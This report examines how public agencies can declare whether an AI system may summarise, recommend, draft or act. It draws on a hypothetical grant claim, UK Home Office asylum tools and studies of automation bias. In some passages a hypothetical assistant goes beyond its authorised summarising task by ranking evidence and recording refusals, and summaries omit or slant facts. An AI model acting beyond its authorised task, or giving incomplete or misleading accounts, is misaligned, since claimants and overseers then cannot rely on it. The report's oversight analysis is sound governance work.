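# Declaring what an AI system is authorised to do: summarising, recommending, drafting and acting

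## What it means to declare an AI system's task

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to handle casework. Some systems summarise long files for officials. Others score applications, write letters, or change records and release payments without anyone checking each step. These tasks go wrong in different ways and need different oversight, so an agency has to decide which of them each system may do.

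The *authorised task* is the function, including its limits, that the agency approves in writing for one AI system in one setting. The *declaration* is the written record of that task, which the agency makes before using the system. A short declaration might read, "Summarise hardship claims for grants officers; do not propose an outcome."

### The four uses

The uses differ in what the system produces and in what a person must still do before the output affects anyone outside the agency.

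Summarising means condensing or restating existing information, leaving an official to form a view, make a decision and see it carried out. Recommending means producing a score, ranking, flag or proposed outcome for a particular case, which an official then accepts or rejects. Drafting means writing a text that takes effect only if a person adopts it, usually by signing or sending it. Acting means changing something outside the system, such as by updating a record, making a payment or sending a message, without a person approving that step, so an official can only notice it afterwards.

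The last definition depends on whether a person must approve the action. If the system prepares a payment that an official must release, the system has not acted in this sense, even though software moves the money.

### One claim, four outputs

A hypothetical agency decides 10,000 claims a year (about 40 every working day) for hardship grants, which are one-off payments to people who cannot pay an urgent bill. Its officials have the power to grant or refuse each claim. The agency has bought an assistant that reads each case file. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes text in response to instructions.

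One claimant wants €900 to clear her rent arrears. The scheme excludes anyone with more than €2,000 in savings. Her file is 46 pages long, and a bank statement on page 12 shows a balance of €2,300. In a letter on page 31, she says that €600 of this belongs to her brother, who has no bank account. If the agency believes her, she has €1,700 and qualifies.

| Authorised use | What the assistant puts out for this claim | What must still happen before it affects her |
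|---|---|---|
| Summarising | "Requests €900 for rent arrears. Bank balance €2,300 (p. 12). €600 belongs to her brother, according to her letter (p. 31)." | An official weighs the letter, decides, and has the decision carried out |
| Recommending | "Proposed outcome: refuse. Savings above the €2,000 limit." | An official accepts or rejects the proposal, and has the decision carried out |
| Drafting | A letter to the claimant: "We cannot award you a grant, because your savings are above €2,000." | An official adopts the letter, with or without changes, and sends it |
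| Acting | The assistant enters "refused" in the case record and emails the letter | Nothing |

In the last three rows, the assistant has overlooked page 31. An official who opens the file can catch this when the output is a proposal or a draft, but once the assistant has acted, the claimant will probably be the first to spot the mistake. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework by engineers at ExxonMobil, describes the same change in failures, from bad advice to unwanted actions once a system acts. Its boundary is a little looser than the one above, because its first "acting" level includes steps that a human approves as well as unapproved steps that someone can reverse or mitigate.

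### Output, decision and action

The output, the decision and the action are easy to confuse. The output is whatever the system produces. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) defines the decision as the selection or authorisation that commits action. The action is the resulting change in the world. Suppose the assistant proposes a refusal at nine, an official confirms it at eleven, and the letter goes out at four. The proposal is the output, the confirmation is the decision, and the sending of the letter is the action.

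Hill also distinguishes forming a judgement from authority, which is permission to commit an organisation, and from accountability, which is the duty to explain oneself to a body that can ask questions. Many people and machines can help to form a judgement while authority stays with one post. An assistant whose summaries every grants officer relies on would help to form 10,000 judgements a year without making any decisions.

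*Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission's non-binding reading of the European Union's AI Act, uses the word "decision" differently. It sorts the outputs of AI systems into four categories: predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A decision is an output that takes effect with no human intervention. These categories do not match the four uses. A summary and a draft letter would both count as content. A fraud score would be a prediction and a proposed refusal a recommendation, though both are recommending in the sense used here. The categories differ because the guidelines were written to establish which software counts as AI, not to divide tasks between staff and software.

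The European Commission observes that recommendations become decisions if they are automatically applied. "Proposed outcome: refuse" is a recommendation if an official reads it and then decides the claim, but the same line becomes a decision if the agency's case-management software acts on it by closing the claim. So nobody can classify a system without knowing what happens to its output.

It also matters what counts as part of "the system". ExxonMobil has a set of AI agents that look for gaps in drilling data, work out the cause and start a repair job. Each agent alone only completes a bounded task that someone has set, but together they pursue a goal, so Zheng and colleagues rate the capability of the whole chain rather than of each agent. A grants agency should also assess the whole chain. A declaration that described the assistant accurately but left out the software that acts on its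 output would mislead readers about what happens to claimants.

Any such system has a provider, which develops it and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. Here the deployer is usually a public agency. EU law makes the provider responsible for stating the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider intends for it. The deployer decides the authorised task, which can be much narrower. For example, a company may sell a general casework assistant to an agency that wants it only for summaries.

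### Where the division comes from

People divided up automated work in this way long before language models. In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank, writing about remotely operated undersea machines, described ten levels of automation, from full human control to full computer autonomy. At one level the computer offers a complete set of options, and at another it narrows them to a few. Because the levels form a single scale, a machine that gathers all the information but decides nothing has no obvious place on it.

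Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single scale with four, one each for information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be at a different level on each. The model is meant to help designers choose which functions to automate and how far. Designers evaluate a choice mainly by its effect on the performance of the people involved, and then by criteria such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. The paper starts from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, which an agency can easily forget when it is counting hours saved.

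Three of the four uses fit these stages fairly well. Summarising covers acquisition and analysis, since the assistant finds the bank statement and the letter and puts them side by side. Recommending is decision selection short of full automation, because the system picks an outcome and a person can overrule it. A bare risk score is a borderline case, since an estimate sounds like analysis. It belongs with recommending because an official who sees a score beside a claimant's name will read it as a hint about what to do. Acting is action implementation at the automatic end, and it need not involve any automated choice. For example, when an assistant sends out refusals that officials have already decided on, and nobody approves each message, the fourth stage is fully automatic even though the third is still fully manual.

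Drafting doesn't correspond to a single stage, because a draft is a form of output that can include the product of several. The part of the letter that sets out the claimant's arrears and bank balance is a summary, while the sentence that refuses her is a recommendation, even if nobody asked the assistant for one. Permission to "draft letters" therefore leaves open the most important point, which is who chooses the outcome. The agency also has to specify whether the official chooses it before the assistant writes the letter, or whether the assistant may fill it in too.

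*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) grants that the stages refine the older levels but objects that full automation remains the implied goal. It also rejects the single scale's assumption that more automation must mean less human control, and treats the two as separate dimensions, so that a good design can have high levels of both. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automated plant, agree with another researcher, Kaber, that models of this type may not describe what operators do in complex systems. That is a serious problem for predicting performance from a chosen level, but less of one for sorting functions, which is all a declaration needs the stages to do. But an agency should not assume that its officials will examine a system's recommendations just because it has labelled the system "recommending".

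### Why the limit has to come from the deployer

The design of older systems did much to limit what they could do. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a statistical model that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. That model can produce a score but cannot write to the family. By contrast, developers train a general-purpose model on broad material, and users then adapt it to particular jobs, often with only instructions in ordinary language. The grants agency could have one model do any of the tasks in the first three rows of the table by changing a sentence in its instructions. The task in the fourth row also requires access to the case records and to outgoing email, and the agency controls that access.

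*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes how an agent could handle one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, at five levels of autonomy. The model, its tools and its computer stay the same, and only the user's involvement changes. At the lowest level, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. At the second, the agent drafts a plan, and the two divide the tasks. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the work while consulting the user, who can pause it and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. At the top two levels, the user only approves or observes. These are sketches and not experiments, but they are enough to show that a model's capability does not determine its role.

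An agent's autonomy, meaning how far it runs without its user, is separate from the range of things it can do. An agent with access only to a calculator might run unsupervised all day. Similarly, an assistant that works through 40 grant files overnight unsupervised is still only summarising if it produces only summaries. A declaration therefore has to specify the function and the supervision separately.

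Feng and colleagues address the developers of agents, whereas Zheng and colleagues give the choice to the organisation that will answer for the results. In their procedure, reviewers first rate what a system can do, which sets a ceiling, and then decide what it may do, given the likely harm, whether anyone can undo it, and who is accountable. They compare this with employment, where a person may be able to do a job alone and still need approval. One of their systems helps engineers who review some 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out multi-step tasks under supervision, but the company lets it only advise, because mistakes in the field are largely irreversible and there is no independent record to check its conclusions against. The company's data-repair agents also work one level below their ceiling, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. Two systems at one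 company are limited evidence. They show that an organisation can deliberately let a system do less than it is able to, but not how many errors this prevents.

The provider can block some uses and warn against others, but it does not know enough to set the limit itself. A general-purpose model has customers in many trades, and its provider does not know this scheme's savings rule or which officials may refuse a claim. New York City's MyCity chatbot is an example of what can go wrong when a deployer relies on a model's general competence. The city built the chatbot on outside models to guide business owners through local rules and, according to Rystrøm and colleagues, launched it without enough testing for that job. It wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

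The same researchers argue that sorting AI by its role in a decision groups together systems that need different handling. A system that "suggests" might produce a single risk score or several paragraphs of prose. They are right, and the criticism also applies to the four uses. Separating drafting from recommending solves only part of the problem. A score from a simple formula that an auditor can inspect and a proposed refusal from a language model are both recommendations, but an official would have to check them in quite different ways. A declaration should therefore name the kind of system as well as its use.

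The agency has to write all this down beforehand, because otherwise nobody can show that the system has departed from its task. A description the agency writes after a complaint will tend to fit whatever the system was doing by then. This can create an accountability gap, in which someone has been harmed and nobody can properly be held responsible.

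## Summarising: condensing a case file for an official

If a grants officer reads only a model's summary of a case file, she sees only the facts the model included. Summarising can therefore influence her decision, even though it looks like the safest of the four uses because an official still decides the claim.

### From file to summary

Software first turns the file into plain text. Scanned letters need a text-recognition program, which can misread a figure. The software then passes the text to the language model with a prompt, an instruction such as "Summarise this claim on one page for a grants officer." If the file is longer than the model can take in at once, the software may have to split it, have the model summarise each part, and then have it summarise those summaries.

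To write a summary, the model selects, compresses and rephrases. Each of these can go wrong in its own way, though they are not separate stages inside the model. In the hardship claim, the model selects the bank statement on page 12 and the letter on page 31, and leaves out most of the other 44 pages. It compresses a page of transactions into "Bank balance €2,300". It rephrases the claimant's explanation as "€600 belongs to her brother, according to her letter". The official reads these sentences instead of the originals.

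A tool can also help an official through a long file without writing anything new about it. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the UK digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026, suggests software that indexes an interview transcript, for example by listing the paragraphs in which an applicant describes torture. An index can miss a passage, as a summary can, but it directs the official to the applicant's own words, which a summary gives her a reason to skip.

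### How summaries go wrong

Every summary leaves things out. An omission does harm when the missing fact would have changed the decision. A summary that gave the claimant's bank balance but left out her letter would contain no false statements and still lead to a wrong refusal. Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements. An official can look up a statement she doubts, but to find an omission she has to read the whole file, which the summary was meant to spare her.

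Summaries are more likely to omit some facts than others. Open Rights Group's lawyers cite research in which language models concentrated on the beginning and end of a text and struggled with the middle. They also cite work showing that models are bad at picking up what a story implies or the emotion it conveys, which is a serious weakness if the text is an interview with someone describing persecution. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) adds that much of the models' training text is in English and from Western sources, which raises the risk of misinterpretation when the speaker's first language isn't English.

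A summary overgeneralises when it drops the limits on a statement, for example by turning "I could not work in March because of my back" into "She is unable to work." Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. Three of them, including GPT-4o, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. These rates may not apply to case files or to models released after early 2025. Overgeneralising would still matter in casework, because eligibility often depends on a date or a condition.

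Wording can also slant a summary whose facts are all correct. "She claims that €600 belongs to her brother" invites more doubt than "She is holding €600 for her brother." Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this with the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority. He made a second version of each record with the person's gender swapped and had several models summarise both. Summaries by Google's Gemma emphasised physical and mental health problems more when the person was a man, and more often played down women's needs. Those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of his measures. The experiment did not measure the care that anyone then received. It does show that two models can treat the same file differently, so an agency cannot assume that a test of one model covers its replacement.

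All of these errors do more damage when the summary gives no page references. An official can check the sentence about the brother in seconds if "(p. 31)" appears beside it; otherwise she has to search the file or trust the summary. References can be false too, but someone can test them. In July 2026 the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2026), in *СМИ*, relayed a Guardian report about a Moroccan woman whose asylum refusal cited an official note on conditions in her country. The appeal judge could not find the note, and the Home Office's country information team could not confirm that it existed. The judge could catch the problem only because the refusal named its source. The judge also thought the decision bore signs of AI use, though nobody has publicly linked the citation to a particular tool.

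### The Home Office's asylum tools

The best-documented case of official summarising comes from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. At the end of September 2025, 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision. For each one, an official must consider the applicant's interview, whose transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and what is known about the country the applicant fled.

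The ministry has a tool for each half of this work. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search answers typed questions by finding and summarising the ministry's country policy notes, which describe the risks in particular countries. These notes already summarise other material, so the search tool produces summaries of summaries. Both tools run on GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London.

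The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*, published in April 2025, covers pilots of both tools in 2024. Some officials had the tool, and a smaller group in the same units worked without it.

| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
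| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged, with and without | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

The 23 minutes are 32% of the time spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that the review time fell from about 72 minutes to about 49. The 37 minutes consist of roughly 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Both figures are rough because officials logged their own cases and the ministry chose the units based on availability. The ministry said it would need a larger sample to judge value for money.

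Technical specialists reviewed every interview summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The ministry did not publish a breakdown of the errors, so outsiders cannot tell how many were inventions and how many were omissions, or whether applicants of some nationalities fared worse.

Six of the 26 users who answered the survey (23%) said they were not fully confident in the summaries. Their doubts matter more than the small number suggests, because the summaries had already passed the specialists' review. Although 77% said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, only 42% thought they gave the right amount of information. Some interviewees complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from, and some said they had saved little time as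 a result. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple.

The evidence on the search tool is weaker. Users reported that it gave enough information and references for 82% of queries, and 79% of survey respondents were confident that it represented the country notes accurately. Two people (5%) were not confident. The ministry published no independent count of wrong answers, and Open Rights Group's lawyers are right to object that users' confidence is a poor substitute. Users who had checked answers against the full notes could judge their accuracy well, but the survey figures don't separate those users from the rest.

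### What the pilots can show about live use

The Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. For the case summaries, this finding covers only cases in which a specialist had already approved the summary, which excludes the cases in which harm was most likely.

In live use, officials have to notice bad summaries themselves. At the pilot's error rate, about 90 of every 1,000 cases would have a summary that a specialist would have removed. The pilot could not measure whether officials would catch these, either by reading the transcript or by sensing that something was off, and that is the most important thing to know about the tool. The ministry could test this without risk to applicants by giving officials closed cases with flawed summaries and counting how many flaws they spot.

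Even for approved summaries, the test was weak. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions in Calibre, the ministry's quality assurance system, and compared the share of "sustained" decisions in each group. The ministry did not publish the sample size. If reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases and about half the decisions were satisfactory, chance alone could easily have produced a gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups. A smaller sample could have hidden a larger effect.

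Calibre scores are also noisy. The borders inspectorate explains in *An inspection of asylum casework* that the scheme grades decisions by the number and seriousness of their errors. Between April 2024 and March 2025, routine sampling rated 51% of decisions satisfactory, while second checks on about 500 decisions rated 28% satisfactory. The second checks may have covered a different mix of cases, but a measure that can move by 23 points between rounds of checking is unlikely to pick up the effect of a sentence missing from a summary. Open Rights Group's lawyers propose the more direct test of measuring how far each tool identifies or misses the facts that matter to the claim.

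The ministry also asked officials whether the summaries had influenced them, and none of those it interviewed thought so. This is weak evidence, because officials who had missed a fact would not know it.

The pilots support only the narrow conclusion that officials who received screened summaries worked faster, by their own account, without any large and obvious drop in quality. The Home Office recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring the tools continuously in the early stages, and fully evaluating them after deployment.

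### After the rollout

The ministry gave the policy search tool to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025. The case summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026.

Specialists kept checking summaries, but only a small sample, and the results were worse than in the pilot. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203, of which 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. In a second stage, 30 of 56 failed, the Electronic Immigration Network reported in *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (October 2026).

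It is unclear what counted as a failure, or how the specialists chose the 56 summaries. The second stage must have included some that had passed the first, since only 45 had failed. The failure rate for the whole sample is 15% if only the second-stage failures count, and 37% if all 30 were new failures. Both figures are well above the pilot's 9%, although the specialists may have used a stricter test the second time. In live use, nobody was required to remove a bad summary before an official saw it.

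Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of cases, based on an estimate that 70,000 were processed in those months. That estimate looks high given a backlog of 62,171 the previous September, but even if the true number were a tenth of it, the specialists would have checked only 3%. The search tool now gets even less scrutiny. In April the minister of state, Alex Norris, told Parliament that specialist testing of the tool was continuing, but in August his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped.

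There is also not much sign so far of the promised speed. From April 2026 the average monthly number of first decisions was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, by Open Rights Group's analysis, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases all affect these figures, so they do not show that the tools slowed anyone down, but they do not prove the 23-minute saving either. In the inspectorate's survey of decision-makers in July 2025, 55 of the 137 who gave a view agreed that AI tools had made them more productive, and 38 disagreed. Most of the respondents who named a tool had used policy search, and only six had used case summarisation. Another 38 said they had used other AI tools, which an evaluation of the two official ones would not cover.

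The inspectorate may look further into this. It has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it plans next year's inspections, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office says it will publish updated evaluations.

### Can a summary help to decide a claim?

In *Asylum*, a written answer of 28 April 2026, Norris (2026) told Parliament on the government's behalf that decision-makers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must first read all the evidence and case notes. The month before, Open Rights Group's lawyers had argued that both tools "funnel, filter and regurgitate" facts that the official is legally bound to consider.

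These statements conflict less than they seem to. Norris was describing who has the authority to decide. The tool proposes no outcome, and a named official has to make the decision. The lawyers were describing how the official forms a judgement, which a tool with no authority can still shape by leaving something out. They accept that the tools cannot legally replace any part of the decision, but they doubt the ministry's further assurance that the tools do not do so in practice. They also concede that no legal problem of overlooked evidence arises if the official properly considers all the source material.

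The dispute is over whether officials read the transcripts. Norris says they have to. Alsherif and Deen reply that nobody requires caseworkers to check the tools' outputs against the source. Both claims can be true, because an official could read a transcript, later decide from the summary, and never compare the two.

The lawyers suspect that officials do not read everything, since it is hard to see how summaries would save time if they did. The argument is good but not conclusive. In the pilot, officials with summaries still spent about 49 minutes reviewing each transcript, which is enough to read many pages. A summary might help an official read faster or save her from rereading an interview she conducted herself, and users did describe it as a refresher. But an official could also have spent those 49 minutes reading the summary closely and skimming the rest. Average times cannot show which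 happened. A log of the pages each official opened would at least show who never opened the transcript.

Heavy caseloads are one reason to expect some skimming. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The lawyers therefore want guidance that forbids reliance on the summaries alone, technical measures that make officials view the source, and an audit trail. The ministry's safeguards in April 2026 were looser. Norris reported that the search tool had no standard operating procedure, though caseworkers had received training and could report faults to a dedicated inbox. Quality checks cover whether the official considered every document, but a reviewer who has only the finished decision would struggle to tell.

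The ministry's description of the tools has also shifted. In October 2026 a spokesperson said officials used them only for "navigating interview records and policy information". That would fairly describe the index the lawyers recommended, but the case summarisation tool writes new text, and in the pilot that text did not direct the reader to any part of the transcript.

### What applicants know

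Applicants could catch many of these errors, since they know what they said, but the Home Office does not tell them about the summaries. In a reply to a freedom of information request, it explained that the tool is an additional aid and that officials must still review the full transcript. Applicants therefore depend on the same unverified assumption about how officials read. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, applicants were still not being told in October 2026.

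Illingworth points out that an applicant may correct the record of her interview but may not see the summary of it. She can make sure the transcript includes a second arrest, for example, but has no way of knowing if the summary leaves it out. If the official refuses the claim without mentioning that arrest, she may conclude that he did not believe her, when he never read about it.

The lawyers argue that fairness gives applicants a right to know that AI is involved and how, and to see the output. They add that inaccurate summaries of personal data would breach data protection law, as would denying people the chance to correct them. This is legal advice commissioned by a campaign group, not a court ruling. Officials could still add a safeguard with little effort by sending the summary to the applicant or her lawyer before deciding, since both have every reason to look for gaps. This would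 take some time and probably lead to some disputes about emphasis. The ministry has also refused to publish the prompt, citing security, so outsiders cannot see what the model is instructed to select.

### A judge who explained his use of AI

The First-tier Tribunal handled the same use differently in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025). The dispute was over which documents the UK tax authority had to hand over in eleven tax appeals, which had about £15 million at stake. Judge Christopher McNall decided it in August 2025 and ended his decision with a section on how he had used AI.

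The judge wrote that he had used AI mainly to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries "only as a first-draft" and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research. He stated that the evaluation, the weighing of arguments and the terms of the order were entirely his own, and he accepted responsibility for the whole text. Judicial guidance made a private version of Microsoft's Copilot available for such work, and what judges enter into it does not become public.

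McNall also explained why this case suited the method. It raised a self-contained procedural question that he could decide on paper. The parties had set out their positions in writing, he heard no evidence, and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. The relevant material was five sets of submissions and their enclosures. Lawyers had written these to make their points easy to find, and the same lawyers would read the decision and could seek permission to appeal if it misstated their case.

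An asylum interview lacks almost all of these features. The applicant is not writing for a busy reader, her credibility may decide the claim, and a small detail can carry great weight. An official should not rely on a tool to summarise an account of torture just because a judge can reasonably use it for a dispute about documents, even if the authorised task is "summarising" in both cases.

His statement is an imperfect model because he did not describe how he checked the summaries or how many errors he found, and the parties learned of the summaries only when they received the decision. Still, the parties now know about the summaries and which parts of the work he kept for himself, while asylum applicants know neither.

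Tribunals have since gone further. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, immigration judges, who face a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals, have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot. They may use it to summarise bundles of evidence, build timelines and list the issues in dispute, but not for analysis. Asylum appeals often depend on credibility, and McNall distinguished such cases from his own. A list of the issues in dispute is also more than a neutral summary, because if the tool omits an issue and the judge does not notice, she may never weigh the evidence on it.

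## Recommending: scores, rankings and proposed outcomes

An output becomes a recommendation when it evaluates a particular case in a way that bears on what the official should do, even if it doesn't mention the decision. A tool that lists the issues in dispute comes close to recommending, because it has to judge what matters in the case.

### Where information becomes a recommendation

In the hardship claim, "Bank balance €2,300 (p. 12)" is information. The assistant could turn it into a recommendation by flagging the claim with "Savings above limit", giving it an eligibility score of 22 out of 100, ranking it 37th of the day's 40 claims by likelihood of qualifying, or proposing a refusal. Each assumes that the brother's €600 belongs to the claimant, but whether it does is the one question the official has to settle. The score is the hardest to challenge. An official who doubts "Savings above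 limit" knows to look for evidence about savings, but she can't tell from a score of 22 what to check.

Suppose the agency has authorised the assistant only to summarise, and a manager asks it to list the documents in each file with the most useful first. The assistant puts the bank statement first, the rent demand second and the claimant's letter nineteenth, behind her gas bills. An official who reads only the first five documents will miss the letter and refuse the claim. The assistant has not proposed an outcome, but a document can only be useful for some purpose. Here the purpose is to decide whether the claimant qualifies, so the order depends on a judgement about which evidence settles the claim.

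Listing the documents by date or page number would involve no view about which are most useful. Nor would a search for the word "savings", if the official typed it herself, because she would have chosen what to look for. The line between summarising and recommending isn't sharp, since summarising also involves choosing what to include, but an agency should still count a ranking by usefulness as recommending. Someone has to check the order as well as the text, and page references, though very helpful for checking summaries, don't help with checking the order.

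A system that ranks people influences who gets scrutiny. If the assistant sorts claims by suspected fraud and officials investigate only the top 50, they will find fraud only among those 50. The results will seem to confirm the ranking even if it is no better than chance.

### How advice sways officials

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer you see, even if it has no bearing on the question. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) had German legal professionals roll loaded dice and then sentence a fictional shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a three. An official who sees a recommendation to refuse before she opens the file also starts from an anchor, and it is harder to set aside than a dice roll because it is usually informative.

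Automation bias depends more on the machine's reputation, and it produces errors in both directions. A grants officer may refuse a claim because of a mistaken flag, or approve one without checking the savings because no flag appeared. A good track record makes this worse. If the assistant's proposals are right 95% of the time, an official who handles ten claims a day will get a wrong one about every two days, and she will learn from the rest that checking is a waste of time.

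The remedies for anchoring and automation bias also differ. An agency can reduce anchoring by hiding the system's proposal until the official has recorded her own view. This is less effective against automation bias, because she may abandon that view as soon as she sees the proposal.

Time pressure strengthens both tendencies. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, observes that reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule (reported in Hindi, 2025, *Green*). Accepting a proposal is then the quickest way to clear a case that looks routine.

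An agency can add to the pressure, perhaps unintentionally, by how it designs a form. Suppose an official can accept a proposal with one click but must spend ten minutes explaining a rejection. If 4 of the day's 40 proposals deserve rejection, doing the job properly takes 40 minutes longer than approving everything. The ten minutes probably matter most in doubtful cases, where the official suspects a mistake but could approve the proposal without feeling guilty.

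### The Home Office's case-prioritisation tool

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has this kind of imbalance. It applies "business rules", fixed conditions that include or exclude records, to suggest the next action on a case. It returns the results in order of priority, and an official accepts or rejects each one.

In October 2024, the campaign group Privacy International described internal documents about IPIC that it had obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asked what would stop officials with heavy backlogs from rubber-stamping the recommendations.

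The department's account appears in the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the UK's information regulator on a request for documents about the tool. The Home Office told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also said IPIC is not a trained model and does no profiling. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system.

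None of this answers the point about effort. An official can ignore encouragement in a user guide, but she has to fill in an explanation every time she rejects a recommendation. Those explanations are useful because they show designers which rules work badly. The department could get the same benefit with less bias towards accepting by also requiring reasons for a random sample of acceptances. The shorter period for changing an acceptance would make sense if accepting started something that was hard to stop, but by the department's own account it doesn't.

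The department's notice also describes the recommendations in two ways. In one passage, IPIC recommends the next immigration action to consider, and accepting the recommendation means that the action is appropriate. In another, it only recommends which case a caseworker should prioritise. Prioritising a case commits the caseworker to very little, but confirming that an action is appropriate leaves her little more to decide.

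Privacy International says the training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which gives residence rights to European citizens. The Home Office denies using IPIC to set bail conditions or impose removal directions. The regulator read the unredacted material and accepted the Home Office's account. But it was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold information, not on whether the tool complies with data protection law or how carefully officials review its advice.

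In August 2025 the group raised the data protection question with the same regulator in a formal complaint, which Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* summarises. The complaint also covers a tool for reviewing the GPS ankle tags of migrants on bail. According to the group, reviewers can only accept or reject the tool's recommendation, and an automated "harm score" sets the minimum time a person stays tagged, which may make the score itself a decision in law. No ruling seems to have been published. Open Rights Group still lists IPIC among the Home Office's tools, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

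The documents show that the design favours accepting recommendations, but not how often officials accept bad ones. The Home Office does not appear to have published the share of recommendations that officials reject.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Experiments can measure what the IPIC documents cannot, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. Three from 2025 are especially relevant.

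*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing unequal effort. In the study, 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the first three suggestions, whether accuracy earned extra money, and whether anyone who flagged an error also had to correct it. Participants who had to make corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Annotating data is much less serious than deciding an immigration case, and officials have professional duties that online participants lack, but the extra work that produced this effect was also small.

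People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while enthusiasts relied too much on the AI's suggestions. Agencies tend to ask their keenest staff to pilot new tools, so they may be choosing their weakest reviewers.

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates with résumés matched for quality, in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. Reminding staff that the system can be wrong may therefore not be enough as an agency's main safeguard.

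Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only on the three flawed cases, the gap on those cases was about twice as large. The trial was small, and since every doctor had taken the course, it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

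There is less evidence on safeguards. In the hiring experiment, taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and status. Such a test may help with biased advice, but it would not help with a factual error such as a miscounted bank balance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an older experiment that is closer to casework, in which 199 people received AI advice on changing the ingredients of meals. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A grants agency could easily adopt the first design by having officials record a provisional view before they see the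 proposed outcome, but it should expect complaints and pressure to remove the step.

### *State v. Loomis*: a court limits a risk score

The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried another safeguard in 2016, when it restricted the use of a score and ordered written warnings about it.

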